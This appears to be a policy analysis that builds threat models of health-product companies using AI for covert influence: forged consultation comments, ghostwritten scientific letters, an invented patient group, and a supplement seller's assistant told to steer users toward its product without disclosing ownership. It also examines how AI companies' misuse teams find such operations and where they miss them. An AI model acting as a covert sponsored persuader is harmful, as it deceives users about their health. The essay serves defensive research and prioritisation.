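Companies often say they would never risk their good name, and for some kinds of misconduct this is believable. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of British financial firms after a regulator announced a fine. The fall due to lost reputation was almost nine times the fine, but it happened only when the firm had wronged people who traded with it, such as customers and investors. When the victims were third parties, share prices if anything rose slightly.

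If the same holds for health companies, which nobody has tested, the manufacturer's customers would not punish it for misleading a ministry, particularly if they opposed the ban too. The fine alone would have to deter it, and would have to exceed $5 million. A fine of about $500,000 could be as strong a deterrent for a drug company that hid a risk from doctors and patients, because the company would be deceiving its own market and the loss of reputation would bring its total loss to $5 million.

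Managers' reputations seem to be a weak restraint when exposure takes decades. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time the PFOA story reached the newspapers, the DuPont managers of the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the coverage.

### Lawful routes that do nearly as well

The manufacturer could use ordinary lobbying instead of a covert campaign. Suppose lobbying would add 8 percentage points to the chance of delay and cost $500,000. Its net value would be $1.1 million, with no risk of scandal. The covert campaign is worth $1 million before counting any risk, so a sensible company would lobby even if the law had no penalty for fake comments.

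The evidence that lobbying works is somewhat better than the evidence on comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 US regulations reviewed by the Office of Management and Budget, a White House office that checks draft rules. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. As with comments, lobbyists may pick rules already likely to change, so the association may overstate their effect.

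Philip Morris International has used this route in Brussels. The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) describes at least six undisclosed meetings between the company and European Commission staff from September 2022 through 2024. Commission staff then acted on the company's behalf three times, over cigarette trade in Turkey and heated tobacco in Mexico. The officials knew who they were talking to, but the public did not. Guidelines under the international tobacco treaty make governments responsible for disclosing such meetings. The EU ombudsman opened an inquiry in August 2026.

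A well-connected company can lobby officials lawfully, so it is less likely to bother with letters from invented citizens. But it may do both, and then the letters only have to add enough to be worth sending, perhaps by helping a friendly official justify what the lobbyists asked for. Fake letters also become relatively more attractive where rules make lobbying harder by keeping officials away from an industry, as the tobacco treaty is meant to.

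### Whether AI leaves more records or fewer

A company that runs a covert campaign risks being exposed by the people who know about it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the cases, more than investors and auditors did. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to the information or could earn a reward. About a dozen people at Philip Morris and its public relations firm were involved in the "sound science" coalition. With AI, a similar campaign could involve far fewer people, leaving fewer who could expose it.

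On the other hand, software keeps logs. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with a generative AI platform from government inspection. A Michigan court protected a woman's AI chats because it considered AI a tool, but she was acting as her own lawyer. In a note on the two cases, *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026), the law firm Saiber advises clients to treat prompts and outputs as material a court could make them hand over.

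One of DuPont's in-house lawyers taught staff how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, then wrote frank emails about the chemical himself, apparently without realising that company servers kept them. Similarly, a marketing manager who would never write "make it look like they're all from different people" in a memo might well type it into a chatbot.

A careful company can run an open model on its own machines and delete the logs, or buy a service with zero data retention, under which the AI provider does not store prompts and answers. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a US Justice Department memo of 3 December tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its staff told an AI system to do and what the system did. The memo mentions zero data retention but creates no duty to keep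 records.

A company that uses AI for an influence operation probably has fewer witnesses to it but, unless it takes care, more documents about it. This may make early exposure less likely, because witnesses can talk at any time, while documents usually come out only when a court or regulator demands them. But the documents may increase the eventual loss for a company that is regularly sued, such as a cigarette or drug maker. A small firm that nobody sues gets the same secrecy with little of the added risk.

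### Four kinds of actor

**Large listed companies** have the most to gain from a delayed rule and the most to lose. They have compliance staff, and some have written policies against this conduct. British American Tobacco's website says that employees must take part in policymaking openly and transparently, as The Examination notes. A determined executive could still break such a policy, but would have to deceive colleagues as well as the ministry. These companies are most likely to do things they could defend in public, such as funding sympathetic scientists or offering customers a letter-writing tool with the company's name in small print. Ghostwriting is also likely, as the Wyeth and Monsanto cases show. They are unlikely to invent thousands of citizens unless a ban threatens the company's main product and V is so large that no realistic penalty compares with it.

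**Trade bodies** can make a campaign worthwhile when it would lose money for any one company. Suppose ten equal companies share the $20 million from a year's delay. One company acting alone would spend $1 million to gain an average of $200,000. If all ten split the cost, each spends $100,000 for the same average gain. The association also takes most of the bad publicity. Broadband for America, which ran the net neutrality campaign, listed AT&T and Comcast as members, but most people don't associate either company with the forged comments. Trade bodies are therefore the most likely to organise mass comment campaigns. They also have a motive to recruit partners that look unlike them, such as patient groups or corner shops. Research by Maraam Dwidar, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

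Small sellers cannot lose more than they own. If a vape shop has $300,000 in assets, a $5 million penalty can take only $300,000, so a 20 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $60,000. Suppose a year's delay to a national rule is worth $200,000 to the shop. A covert campaign that raises the chance of delay by 10 percentage points is then worth only $20,000, so the shop has little reason to run one. Deceiving customers is more attractive because the seller keeps the whole gain at once. Small sellers are therefore much more likely to make false health claims, post fake reviews or run a chatbot that quietly favours their own products than to send fake comments to a ministry.

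**Hired agencies** get their fee whether or not the rule changes, so p and V don't affect their decision. They compare the fee with the cost of doing the work and the risk of being caught cutting corners. In 2017 several firms chose to forge comments. Those firms paid roughly $5 million in penalties, but if they had expected only a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would have been $1 million, against a campaign worth $4.2 million. The client can truthfully say that it never asked for forgeries. A reviewer who can see the contract should check whether it pays per comment and whether the client ever telephoned any of the supposed commenters.

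## Writing the threat models: four worked examples

Motives differ so much between companies that a threat model should describe one sponsor seeking one decision. It should fit on a page, so that a busy editor or official will read it and a critic can quickly find the weakest entry. This template has eight entries.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and stake | Who would pay, and what they stand to gain or lose, in money if possible |
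| Decision targeted | Who decides, by when, and what the sponsor wants them to do |
| Steps | Each task in order, with the person or firm that performs it |
| What AI adds | How each task would change if the sponsor had no AI |
| Traces | What each step leaves behind, and who could find it |
| Harm | Who suffers if the campaign works, how badly and for how long |
| Likelihood | A range, the period or event it covers, and the reasons for both ends |
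| What would change it | Evidence that would raise the range, and evidence that would lower it |

AI comes fourth because its contribution depends on the tasks, and the tasks depend on the decision. Naming a person or firm for every step shows where information is missing. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the consultant Matt Klink took credit for the email campaign against Southern California's gas appliance rules and used CiviClick's software, but he did not answer questions about who paid. A threat model of that campaign would therefore have no name for the most important step, paying for it.

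A likelihood estimate needs a unit, and the four examples use the number of companies, out of 100 in the sponsor's position, that would run the campaign. The estimate should be a range wide enough that the writer would be surprised if the true number fell outside it. Before choosing the range, the writer should ask whether the sponsor could get the same result lawfully.

The companies below are fictional and the ranges are judgments. Known cases inform them, but nobody has counted how often companies do these things.

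### Mass comments against a flavour ban

| Entry | Flavoured nicotine pouches |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and stake | A manufacturer, or a trade body acting for several; a year's delay is worth $20 million |
| Decision targeted | A health ministry's choice to adopt, soften or postpone a ban after a six-week consultation |
| Steps | Executives approve the budget; an agency writes the message; shops and email lists reach customers; a language model writes the comments; customers send them, or software does so under invented names |
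| What AI adds | Different wording in every comment, and fewer people who know about the campaign |
| Traces | Posters, emails and the tool itself; the same arguments in differently worded comments; submission times; invoices |
| Harm | Addiction and illness that the ban would have prevented during a delay; officials discount comments from real customers |
| Likelihood, per major consultation | 25–60% for a tool whose comments do not name the company; 2–10% for invented citizens |
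| What would change it | Up: a payment from the company to the organiser. Down: most of a random sample of senders confirm that they wrote or approved their comments |

The model has two ranges because a company can publicly defend a letter-writing tool, but not invented people. It may not need to invent people anyway. CiviClick's chief executive said the California campaign contacted more than half a million people and produced more than 20,000 messages, or about four per hundred people contacted. At that rate, a pouch maker with 200,000 customer addresses would get about 8,000 comments. The true rate may be lower. When GovTech reported on the district's checks, only five of the supposed senders had replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. A sponsor without a customer list would be most tempted to invent people.

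The British consultation of 2023 barely changes the estimate for companies, since nobody knows who sent the fake responses, but it does help with the harm entry. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that if officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported them. The officials noticed the fakes, and the ban went ahead. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the fakes did not follow the route a person takes through the form, and that many were duplicates sent in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. Such a crude campaign has little chance of success if officials check the responses.

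Evidence is mixed on whether responses to the EU's tobacco tax consultation were coordinated. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects 'Coordinated' Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes thousands of largely anonymous responses with industry arguments, and suspected fakes in the names of public health experts, all filed in the final hours. The European Commission did not say who was responsible. An opinion piece in The Critic cites an analysis by Clearing the Air, a website that defends nicotine alternatives, which found very little repeated text and no suspicious surges. The responses are public, so a reviewer can recount them, but a lack of repeated text is weaker evidence against coordination now that language models can easily vary the wording.

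The likelihood also depends on what an open submission would achieve. The British consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. The government summarised their views but gave them no weight in its decision, citing its obligations under the international tobacco treaty. A cigarette company therefore gains almost nothing by responding there under its own name. No such treaty covers food, so a soft drinks company can expect officials to consider its signed objections to a sugar tax. For that company, 10–35 per cent would be a fairer range for the unlabelled tool.

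### Harm arithmetic for one vote

Pouch bans are new, so a forecast of the deaths that one would prevent would be mostly guesswork. The California case offers better numbers. The South Coast Air Quality Management District expected the gas appliance rules that its board rejected to avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Assume that the email campaign had a 5 per cent chance of tipping the vote:

0.05 × 2,500 = 125 expected deaths

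This average combines a 95 per cent chance that the campaign changed nothing with a 5 per cent chance that it caused about 2,500 deaths. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 5% chance of tipping the vote, 2,500 deaths | 125 |
| The chance of tipping the vote was 1% | 25 |
| The chance of tipping the vote was 20% | 500 |
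| The rules would have averted 4,000 deaths | 200 |
| The board adopts similar rules five years later | 25 |
| A court would have had an even chance of striking the rules down | About 63 |
| An honest version of the campaign would have had half the effect | About 63 |

The 5 per cent is invented, and it has the largest effect on the result. Agency insiders told reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which normally receives at most a handful of comments on an item. But the federal prosecutor for the region had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Either the threat or the local governments' opposition could have produced the same vote without the emails.

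The estimate of deaths the rules would prevent is also uncertain. Associated Press' *Southern California air regulators weigh a plan to phase out gas furnaces* (2025) gives 2,490 over 26 years, while Legal Planet's *These SoCal clean air rules are being smeared* (2025) gives the same number over 25. An undated fact sheet from the district, South Coast AQMD, put the figure at 4,000 for rules that would move homes to zero-emission appliances. The version the board rejected relied on fees and sales targets, so the district may already have softened the rules before the emails arrived. An analyst who looks only at the final vote would miss the cause of any such change.

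The last row of the table matters most here. The 5 per cent covers the whole campaign, including messages from people who genuinely opposed the rules. Two of the five senders who replied to the district confirmed their messages. Only the part of the 5 per cent that depended on concealment or false senders counts as harm from an influence operation. AI's share is unknown but smaller still.

The calculation also starts from a campaign that happened. Someone writing before the vote would also have to multiply by the chance that a company would run one. If that chance were 40 per cent, the expected deaths would fall from 125 to 50.

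### Reviews and letters during a lawsuit

| Entry | A weedkiller that claimants blame for cancer |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and stake | The manufacturer, facing 5,000 claims and a possible $2 billion settlement |
| Decision targeted | A regulator's choice whether to require a cancer warning, which the claimants' lawyers would cite |
| Steps | Company scientists choose the studies to answer; staff or a writing firm draft the replies with a language model; outside academics sign; journals publish; the company cites the papers to the regulator |
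| What AI adds | A lot for letters and for reanalysing public data, little for reviews, nothing for finding people to sign |
| Traces | Academics who suddenly write many letters about one product; payments missing from their declarations; drafts, emails and AI prompts in company files |
| Harm | People use the product without a warning for longer; no harm from the missing warning if the product is safe |
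| Likelihood, over five years of lawsuits | 10–40% for at least one paper or letter that the company wrote and did not disclose |
| What would change it | Up: a contract with a writing firm, or one unusual argument in letters from unconnected signers. Down: files opened by a court that show the company disclosing its role each time |

Wyeth and Monsanto justify the upper end of the range, though nobody has yet caught a company using a language model this way.

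A lawsuit makes a helpful paper more valuable to the company, but it also gives the other side a right to search the company's files. Lawsuits made Monsanto's ghostwriting email public about two years after an employee wrote it. A careful company might therefore stop ghostwriting once claims arrive, so a model of the same company five years before the first claim should have a higher range for ghostwriting.

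The company can also lawfully put its case to a jury by paying a scientist to testify, and the claimants' lawyers can ask about the fee. Hiding a paper's authors is more useful with regulators, doctors and journalists, who read the paper without hearing a cross-examination. That is why the decision in the table is a regulator's.

The harm could be zero even if the misconduct is proven, as European regulators' response to the glyphosate review suggests. A reviewer should not include every cancer that the claimants blame on the product in the harm entry, because the papers can be responsible only for harm from the period in which they delayed a warning, and only if the product causes cancer.

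### An assistant that favours its owner's supplement

| Entry | A herbal supplement for blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and stake | An online seller that earns $60 a month from each customer |
| Decision targeted | Each user's choice between the supplement, a prescribed medicine and a visit to a doctor |
| Steps | The seller writes the assistant's instructions; a software firm connects a language model; a health app brings in users |
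| What AI adds | Nearly everything, since a personal salesman for every visitor would cost more than the sales |
| Traces | The instructions and chat logs; advice that changes when a tester swaps the brand names; warnings that appear only beside rival products |
| Harm | Wasted money for most users; strokes and heart attacks among those who give up a medicine that works |
| Likelihood, over two years, for a seller with its own assistant | 15–50% that it steers users without saying who owns it |
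| What would change it | Up: test conversations that find the bias in several similar apps. Down: clear labels, and answers that match medical guidelines |

The unit matters most in this case. It is nearly certain that at least one supplement seller somewhere will do this, but that prediction doesn't help a regulator decide how many apps to test. The regulator needs the rate among sellers that run an assistant.

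Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment is a reason not to set the range higher. A label and a warning reduced sales of the sponsored books only slightly, if at all, while telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced them a lot. If the same holds for supplements, a seller loses little by disclosing that the assistant is its own. The sellers who conceal this would then mostly be those who never thought about labels or who expect customers to distrust the brand.

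An honest label does not remove the harm, because a user who knows who owns the assistant may still stop taking a blood pressure tablet after a conversation focused on its side effects.

Nobody has measured how often a conversation like this would persuade a patient to stop a medicine, so the harm entry cannot have a number yet. The harm also depends on what users would have done otherwise. For a user who was taking no medicine and had no plan to see a doctor, the main harm is losing $60 a month.

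### A patient organisation with few real patients

| Entry | A costly drug for a poorly understood illness |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and stake | A small drug company whose only product would earn $100 million a year if the health service paid for it |
| Decision targeted | A funding committee's vote, before which it invites evidence from patients |
| Steps | An agency registers the organisation and hires a spokeswoman; a language model writes members' stories and survey answers; the spokeswoman sends them to the committee |
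| What AI adds | Hundreds of members whose stories differ and stay consistent for months; nothing for a hearing in person |
| Traces | One donor in the accounts; no local meetings; no clinic that knows the members; survey answers with similar timings or email addresses |
| Harm | The health service pays for a weak drug and has less money for other patients; committees stop trusting real patient groups |
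| Likelihood, per funding decision | 0.5–5% |
| What would change it | Up: the committee accepts written stories without checking who sent them. Down: it hears patients in person, or asks their doctors to confirm the diagnosis |

The range is low because real patients are available. The pain groups that opioid makers funded already had members, a history and people who could answer questions. A company with a new drug for a common illness can also fund an existing group and declare the money. The temptation to invent a group is greater when an illness is so rare or newly recognised that it has none. Even then, a small charity with 40 real members that reports 4,000 is more likely than one with no patients at all, because a charity needs real people to attend its meetings.

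Invented patients are already a problem in research. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* describes an international online survey of people with Long COVID in which the team had to close the link because of fraudulent responses. To identify fakes, the researchers checked how long each person took, where the answers came from, and whether email addresses looked odd or repeated. They kept only 17 per cent of the responses from the first round and 49 per cent from the second, a week later. They removed many of the others because they were incomplete, so the share of fakes is unknown.

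Nothing connects that fraud to a company, but it means a charity could run a survey, collect hundreds of invented answers and send the results to a funding committee in good faith. A reviewer who finds fake members should therefore ask who gained from them before accusing the drug company.

### How threat models go wrong

Many threat models begin with a tool. Some press coverage attributed the British consultation fraud to "AI bots", and a ministry that built its model on that phrase might buy software to detect AI-written text. According to Bot Mutiny, the 90,835 flagged responses contained only ticked boxes and no text, and 90,833 of them answered only three questions. A writer who began with the decision about disposable vapes would have asked how someone could distort the count, and ticking boxes by machine would have been among the first answers.

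Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, also start from the technology. They tested how easily eight language models would produce misinformation and other banned content, then described a seven-day campaign by AI agents against a heart medicine. The campaign has fictional patients and a target audience, but no sponsor who would profit and no official whose decision it was meant to change. The report achieves its purpose of warning military communicators about what someone could build, but a medicines regulator could not use it to decide which companies to watch. The easiest signs of the mistake of starting from the technology are a first page about models and a sponsor called "adversaries" or "malicious actors".

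Treating capacity as intention is a related mistake. A drug company or a university could build those agents today, but that ability has no bearing on whether either would. Reviewers can spot the mistake by reading the reasons under the likelihood entry. If those reasons are all about what the software can do, the writer has estimated feasibility, not likelihood.

A threat model that leaves out the lawful alternative makes covert campaigns look more attractive than they are. An Australian team looked at 13 government consultations during the debate over vaping laws and reported in InSight+ (2025) that 406 of the 6,198 submissions came from the tobacco and vape industries or from people and organisations that had received money or other benefits from them. Companies commonly lobby through signed submissions, so a writer who predicts that a company will pose as ordinary citizens should be able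 to explain why it would not just lobby openly. Sometimes there is a good reason, as with cigarette companies in Britain, whose openly stated views carry no weight.

Precise scores are an easy mistake to spot, but it is hard to get people to give them up. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia give one model a misinformation score of 5.75 per cent and another 80 per cent, and attach labels from "Low" to "Critical". The scores measure the share of the team's own prompts that produced banned answers, so they are reasonable as test results, but they don't measure how probable a campaign is. The account of the heart medicine campaign also credits it with a 35 per cent rise in searches for natural supplements, without giving a comparison group. A writer who cannot say what evidence would have halved a score has no grounds for the number, and a wide range would be more honest.

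### Ranking the four

The mass comments rank first by expected harm, followed by the reviews and letters, the supplement assistant, and the invented patient organisation. Other reviewers could reasonably swap the middle two.

Mass comments have the highest likelihood for a single named company, and they target a decision that affects a whole population. Philip Morris has already run the milder version. Officials rarely change a rule because of the number of comments, so the chance of tipping a decision should be small. But in the California calculation, even a 1 per cent chance gave 25 expected deaths from one vote in one region.

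The reviews and letters could do more damage in a single case, because a paper can stay in use for decades. They rank lower because lawsuits make exposure more likely and because the company still needs people to sign them. If a court file showed a company using a language model to produce signed letters, the reviews and letters would move to the top.

The assistant threat model is the least certain of the four. AI adds more to it than to any of the others, but most users would lose only money, and there is no known case in health. A trial in which such an assistant persuaded patients to stop taking an effective medicine would be enough to rank it first. An AI company might reasonably rank it first already, since its own model could be giving the advice and its own logs would contain the evidence.

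The invented patient organisation ranks last because paying a real one is easier, safer and more convincing. Committees that take evidence only in writing should rank the invented one higher.

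## Deciding how much weight commercial actors deserve beside states

To decide how many hours to take from its work on foreign states, a planning team needs to know how much attention health-product companies get now and how the harm they might do compares with the harm states might do. Ranking company campaigns against one another is not enough to decide this. Attention is easier to measure than harm, because AI companies publish reports on the users they ban for misuse.

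### What the misuse reports count

OpenAI's series of reports is the easiest to count. At least seven of its reports from 2025 and 2026 describe covert influence operations, from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) to *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Together they contain 20 cases.

| Report | Linked to China, Russia or Iran | Others |
|---|---|---|
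| February 2025 | 2 | 1 (Ghana's presidential election) |
| June 2025 | 5 | 1 (Philippine politics) |
| October 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 3 | 1 (an alleged cult leader in Argentina) |
| June 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 3 |

Of the 20 cases, eight point to China, six to Russia and three to Iran. None involves a company defending a health product. Some of the 17 cases that point to those countries may not be state operations, because in several OpenAI knew only where the users probably were. For one of the two Chinese groups in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

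Other companies' reports can't be combined with OpenAI's because they count different things. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) groups misuse of its Gemini model by country, and Iranian groups did most of the influence work it describes. Meta counts the networks it removes from Facebook and Instagram, whether or not they used AI, and in early 2025 these came from China, Iran and Romania. In 2025 Anthropic described an operation that sold political influence to several clients, and OpenAI's October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links that operation to a group OpenAI had banned the year before. These reports also emphasize politics and a few countries, but the exact share is known only for OpenAI.

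### Why no cases is weak evidence

Because none of the 20 cases involved a health company, we can be 95 per cent confident that health companies account for at most about 15 per cent of the operations that OpenAI catches and publishes. But we can infer little from this about the operations it misses. If OpenAI is ten times as likely to catch a state campaign as a health company's campaign, health companies could be running up to 64 per cent of all campaigns and still be absent from the 20 cases.

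Such a gap is plausible because of how OpenAI finds its cases. It doesn't offer its services in China or Russia, so users there break its rules as soon as they connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. Its investigators also look at the language of the prompts and whether activity follows office hours in mainland China. A marketing manager in Rotterdam with a paid account would show none of these signs. Some investigations began with tips from Meta, which can see fake Facebook pages but not comments sent to a ministry.

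OpenAI also chooses what to publish. In February 2025 it said it hoped its two China cases would help others prepare for what authoritarian governments might do with AI. The June 2026 report covers two Chinese campaigns that almost nobody saw. One opposed building data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other appeared connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked users' data. The findings may well be correct, but a small campaign against a rival industry would probably not have received its own report.

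OpenAI's impact ratings also suit some campaigns better than others. They use the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. An operation that stays on one platform scores 1, and one that reaches the mainstream media scores 4. Category 6 includes operations that provoke a policy response. A fake comment sent straight to an official needs no public audience, so it could provoke a policy response and still look like a 1 to anyone who counts views.

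### Definitions and safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by actors who hide their identity or intentions. That definition would cover a company, such as a manufacturer that sent a ministry comments under the names of invented nurses.

Other definitions exclude companies' own campaigns. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* counts an account as inauthentic only if it shares pro-China or pro-Russia content, among other conditions. That is reasonable for a study of those two countries, but the study is not evidence that companies do less than states. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from a European centre that studies hybrid threats, also concentrates on networks linked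 to China and Russia. CSIS, a Washington think tank, discusses companies (2025), but as victims of foreign campaigns.

The European Union's diplomatic service uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for manipulative, coordinated behaviour that threatens political processes, including behaviour by non-state actors. Because the behaviour must be foreign, Philip Morris International's comment tool could arguably qualify, since the company is American, but an identical tool run by a Dutch manufacturer in the Netherlands probably could not. Officials who work on foreign interference have little reason to pursue either company, since their job is mostly to deal with hostile governments.

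AI developers take a different approach in their safety frameworks, assessing what a model can do before considering who might use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, included persuasion until April 2025. OpenAI then removed it and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its misuse investigations. That choice is defensible if persuasion is unlikely to cause the severe harm the framework is meant to address, but it means that OpenAI now relies more on its investigators, whose published cases include no health company.

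Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models agree to assess. The code's description covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so health officials could be among the targets. Neither document exempts manipulation by companies. Smaller campaigns could still be missed, because a developer could carefully assess its model for severe, society-wide manipulation and never test whether it would write 9,000 letters about nicotine pouches.

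### The argument for more weight

The case for giving companies more weight rests on four premises: they have run covert campaigns before, AI makes parts of that work cheaper, they still have a motive to do it, and current defences are aimed at other actors.

The first premise holds in a weak form. The known cases show that some companies are willing to run covert campaigns, which is all the argument requires, but they can't show how common such campaigns are.

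The usual objection about cost is that distribution matters more than writing. One of the Russian cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is close to a natural experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven posts, and six different accounts on X published six of them. The most successful post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The posts cost equally little to write, so the difference in followers probably explains the difference in views.

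This is a bigger problem for a small supplement seller that hopes AI will make it influential than for a cigarette company that can put a QR code in every tobacco shop. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* cites a January 2023 forecast by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford that generative AI would bring more actors into influence operations and lead to more outsourcing. For health companies, more outsourcing seems the likelier change, since the large ones could already afford to run a campaign.

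The weakest premise is that companies have a motive to run these operations, because a large company can usually get a similar result by lobbying openly. The premise is more plausible for trade bodies, and for cigarette companies in countries where officials disregard submissions made in the companies' own names.

AI companies can see how people use their models, but they mostly look for influence operations by foreign governments. The claim that defenders overlook commercial operations is therefore right about AI companies, but it is much too strong about other defenders. Journalists and officials have already exposed campaigns on nicotine rules, and trial lawyers can demand a company's emails, which nobody can do to a Russian government contractor. But these defenders rarely see the prompts that produced a text, and they often get involved only after the decision the campaign was meant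 to influence.

So the conclusion is stronger for AI companies' misuse teams than for society as a whole. It also leaves open how much more weight commercial actors should get, and three objections are relevant to that question.

### States and the worst outcomes

A state campaign can do things that a soft drinks company would not attempt. The Chinese law enforcement programme in the February 2026 report had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to a ChatGPT user who edited its status reports, it harassed dissidents, forged documents and impersonated American officials. It also planned to target the politician who is now Japan's prime minister, partly by sending Japanese politicians fake emails from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, and the programme apparently went ahead without its help.

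State campaigns also seem to be reaching further. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report of this kind, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, and none of the five operations in it scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a Russian and an Iranian campaign scores of 4 and 5 in October 2026.

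States also run influence operations about health. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, where many people had no other vaccine yet. A campaign like that could cause more deaths than delaying a flavour ban by a year.

Comparing expected harm takes many assumptions, so it helps to write them down. The World Health Organization puts deaths from tobacco at more than 7 million a year, including about 1.6 million among non-smokers. Assume that the tobacco rules governments propose in a given year would together cut those deaths by 1 per cent, or 70,000 a year. Assume also that a company runs a covert comment campaign against 40 per cent of the rules, which is near the middle of the range in the flavour-ban threat model, and that each campaign raises the chance of a year's delay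 by 2 percentage points.

70,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 560 expected deaths

Most of these deaths would come decades later, because smoking kills slowly. If state operations had the yearly chance of causing a war with 100,000 deaths shown in the last column of the table, they would do the same expected harm.

| Assumption | Expected deaths from one year's campaigns | Matching chance of a war |
|---|---|---|
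| Starting point | 560 | 1 in 180 |
| Each campaign adds 10 points to the chance of delay | 2,800 | 1 in 36 |
| Each campaign adds 0.2 points | 56 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Delays last three years | 1,680 | 1 in 60 |
| Honest lobbying would have caused half the delay anyway | 280 | 1 in 360 |

Nobody can say whether AI-enabled propaganda raises the yearly chance of such a war by 1 in 180 or 1 in 18,000. I would not trust any ranking of the two threats that depends on this number. The calculation also attributes the whole effect of the comment campaigns to AI, though some would have gone ahead without it, and it leaves out alcohol, food and medicines.

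The objection shows that companies shouldn't come first everywhere, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. If state operations did ten times as much expected harm and a team divided its hours in proportion, companies would still get one hour in eleven. At that share, about two of every 20 cases would involve companies, though about 15 per cent of the time a set of 20 would include none by chance. The published count therefore cannot prove neglect either. The search methods are better evidence of neglect, because they would miss a company even if one were present.

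Dividing hours of investigation in proportion to harm is a rough rule. A better rule would compare how much harm the next hour would prevent. That could favour companies, because nobody has done the easy searches yet, or states, if company accounts turn out to look just like ordinary marketing.

### Hired firms already appear in the reports

Counting the 20 cases by country understates how many involve commercial businesses. OpenAI identifies or suspects a hired or private operator in at least five.

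- OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) links the Ghana campaign, which backed Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, to DigitSol, a business with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.
- OpenAI's June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links comments praising the Philippine president to Comm&Sense, a marketing company.
- The February 2026 report traces part of the campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader, to an operator for hire in Pakistan.
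- A Russian operation called "Stop News", in the October 2025 report, looked to OpenAI like the work of a marketing company.
- The operators of the data centre campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments.

Two of these businesses also did ordinary commercial work. The Comm&Sense accounts produced marketing materials, and the Stop News accounts wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. In another case, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The most ambitious proposal on the list had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Fake engagement is also sold openly, and NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) tests how well social media platforms stop it.

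Part of the gap comes from how reports label cases. Filing a case under "Russia" can hide the fact that an advertising business did the work. But relabelling would not close the gap, because the campaigns served governments, politicians and one accused man, and none of the clients had a health product to protect. Every misuse case should therefore list the operator and whoever stood to gain separately, so that readers can see that commercial operators are common in these reports but commercial beneficiaries are missing.

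Two entries would also help with cases where a state and a company want the same thing. OpenAI describes a Chinese network that attacked Lynas, an Australian rare earths company, over a plant it planned in Texas. Analysts thought the aim was to protect China's hold on the market. CSIS places commercial goals high among the reasons governments target foreign companies. State and company interests are especially hard to separate in tobacco, because China's government owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

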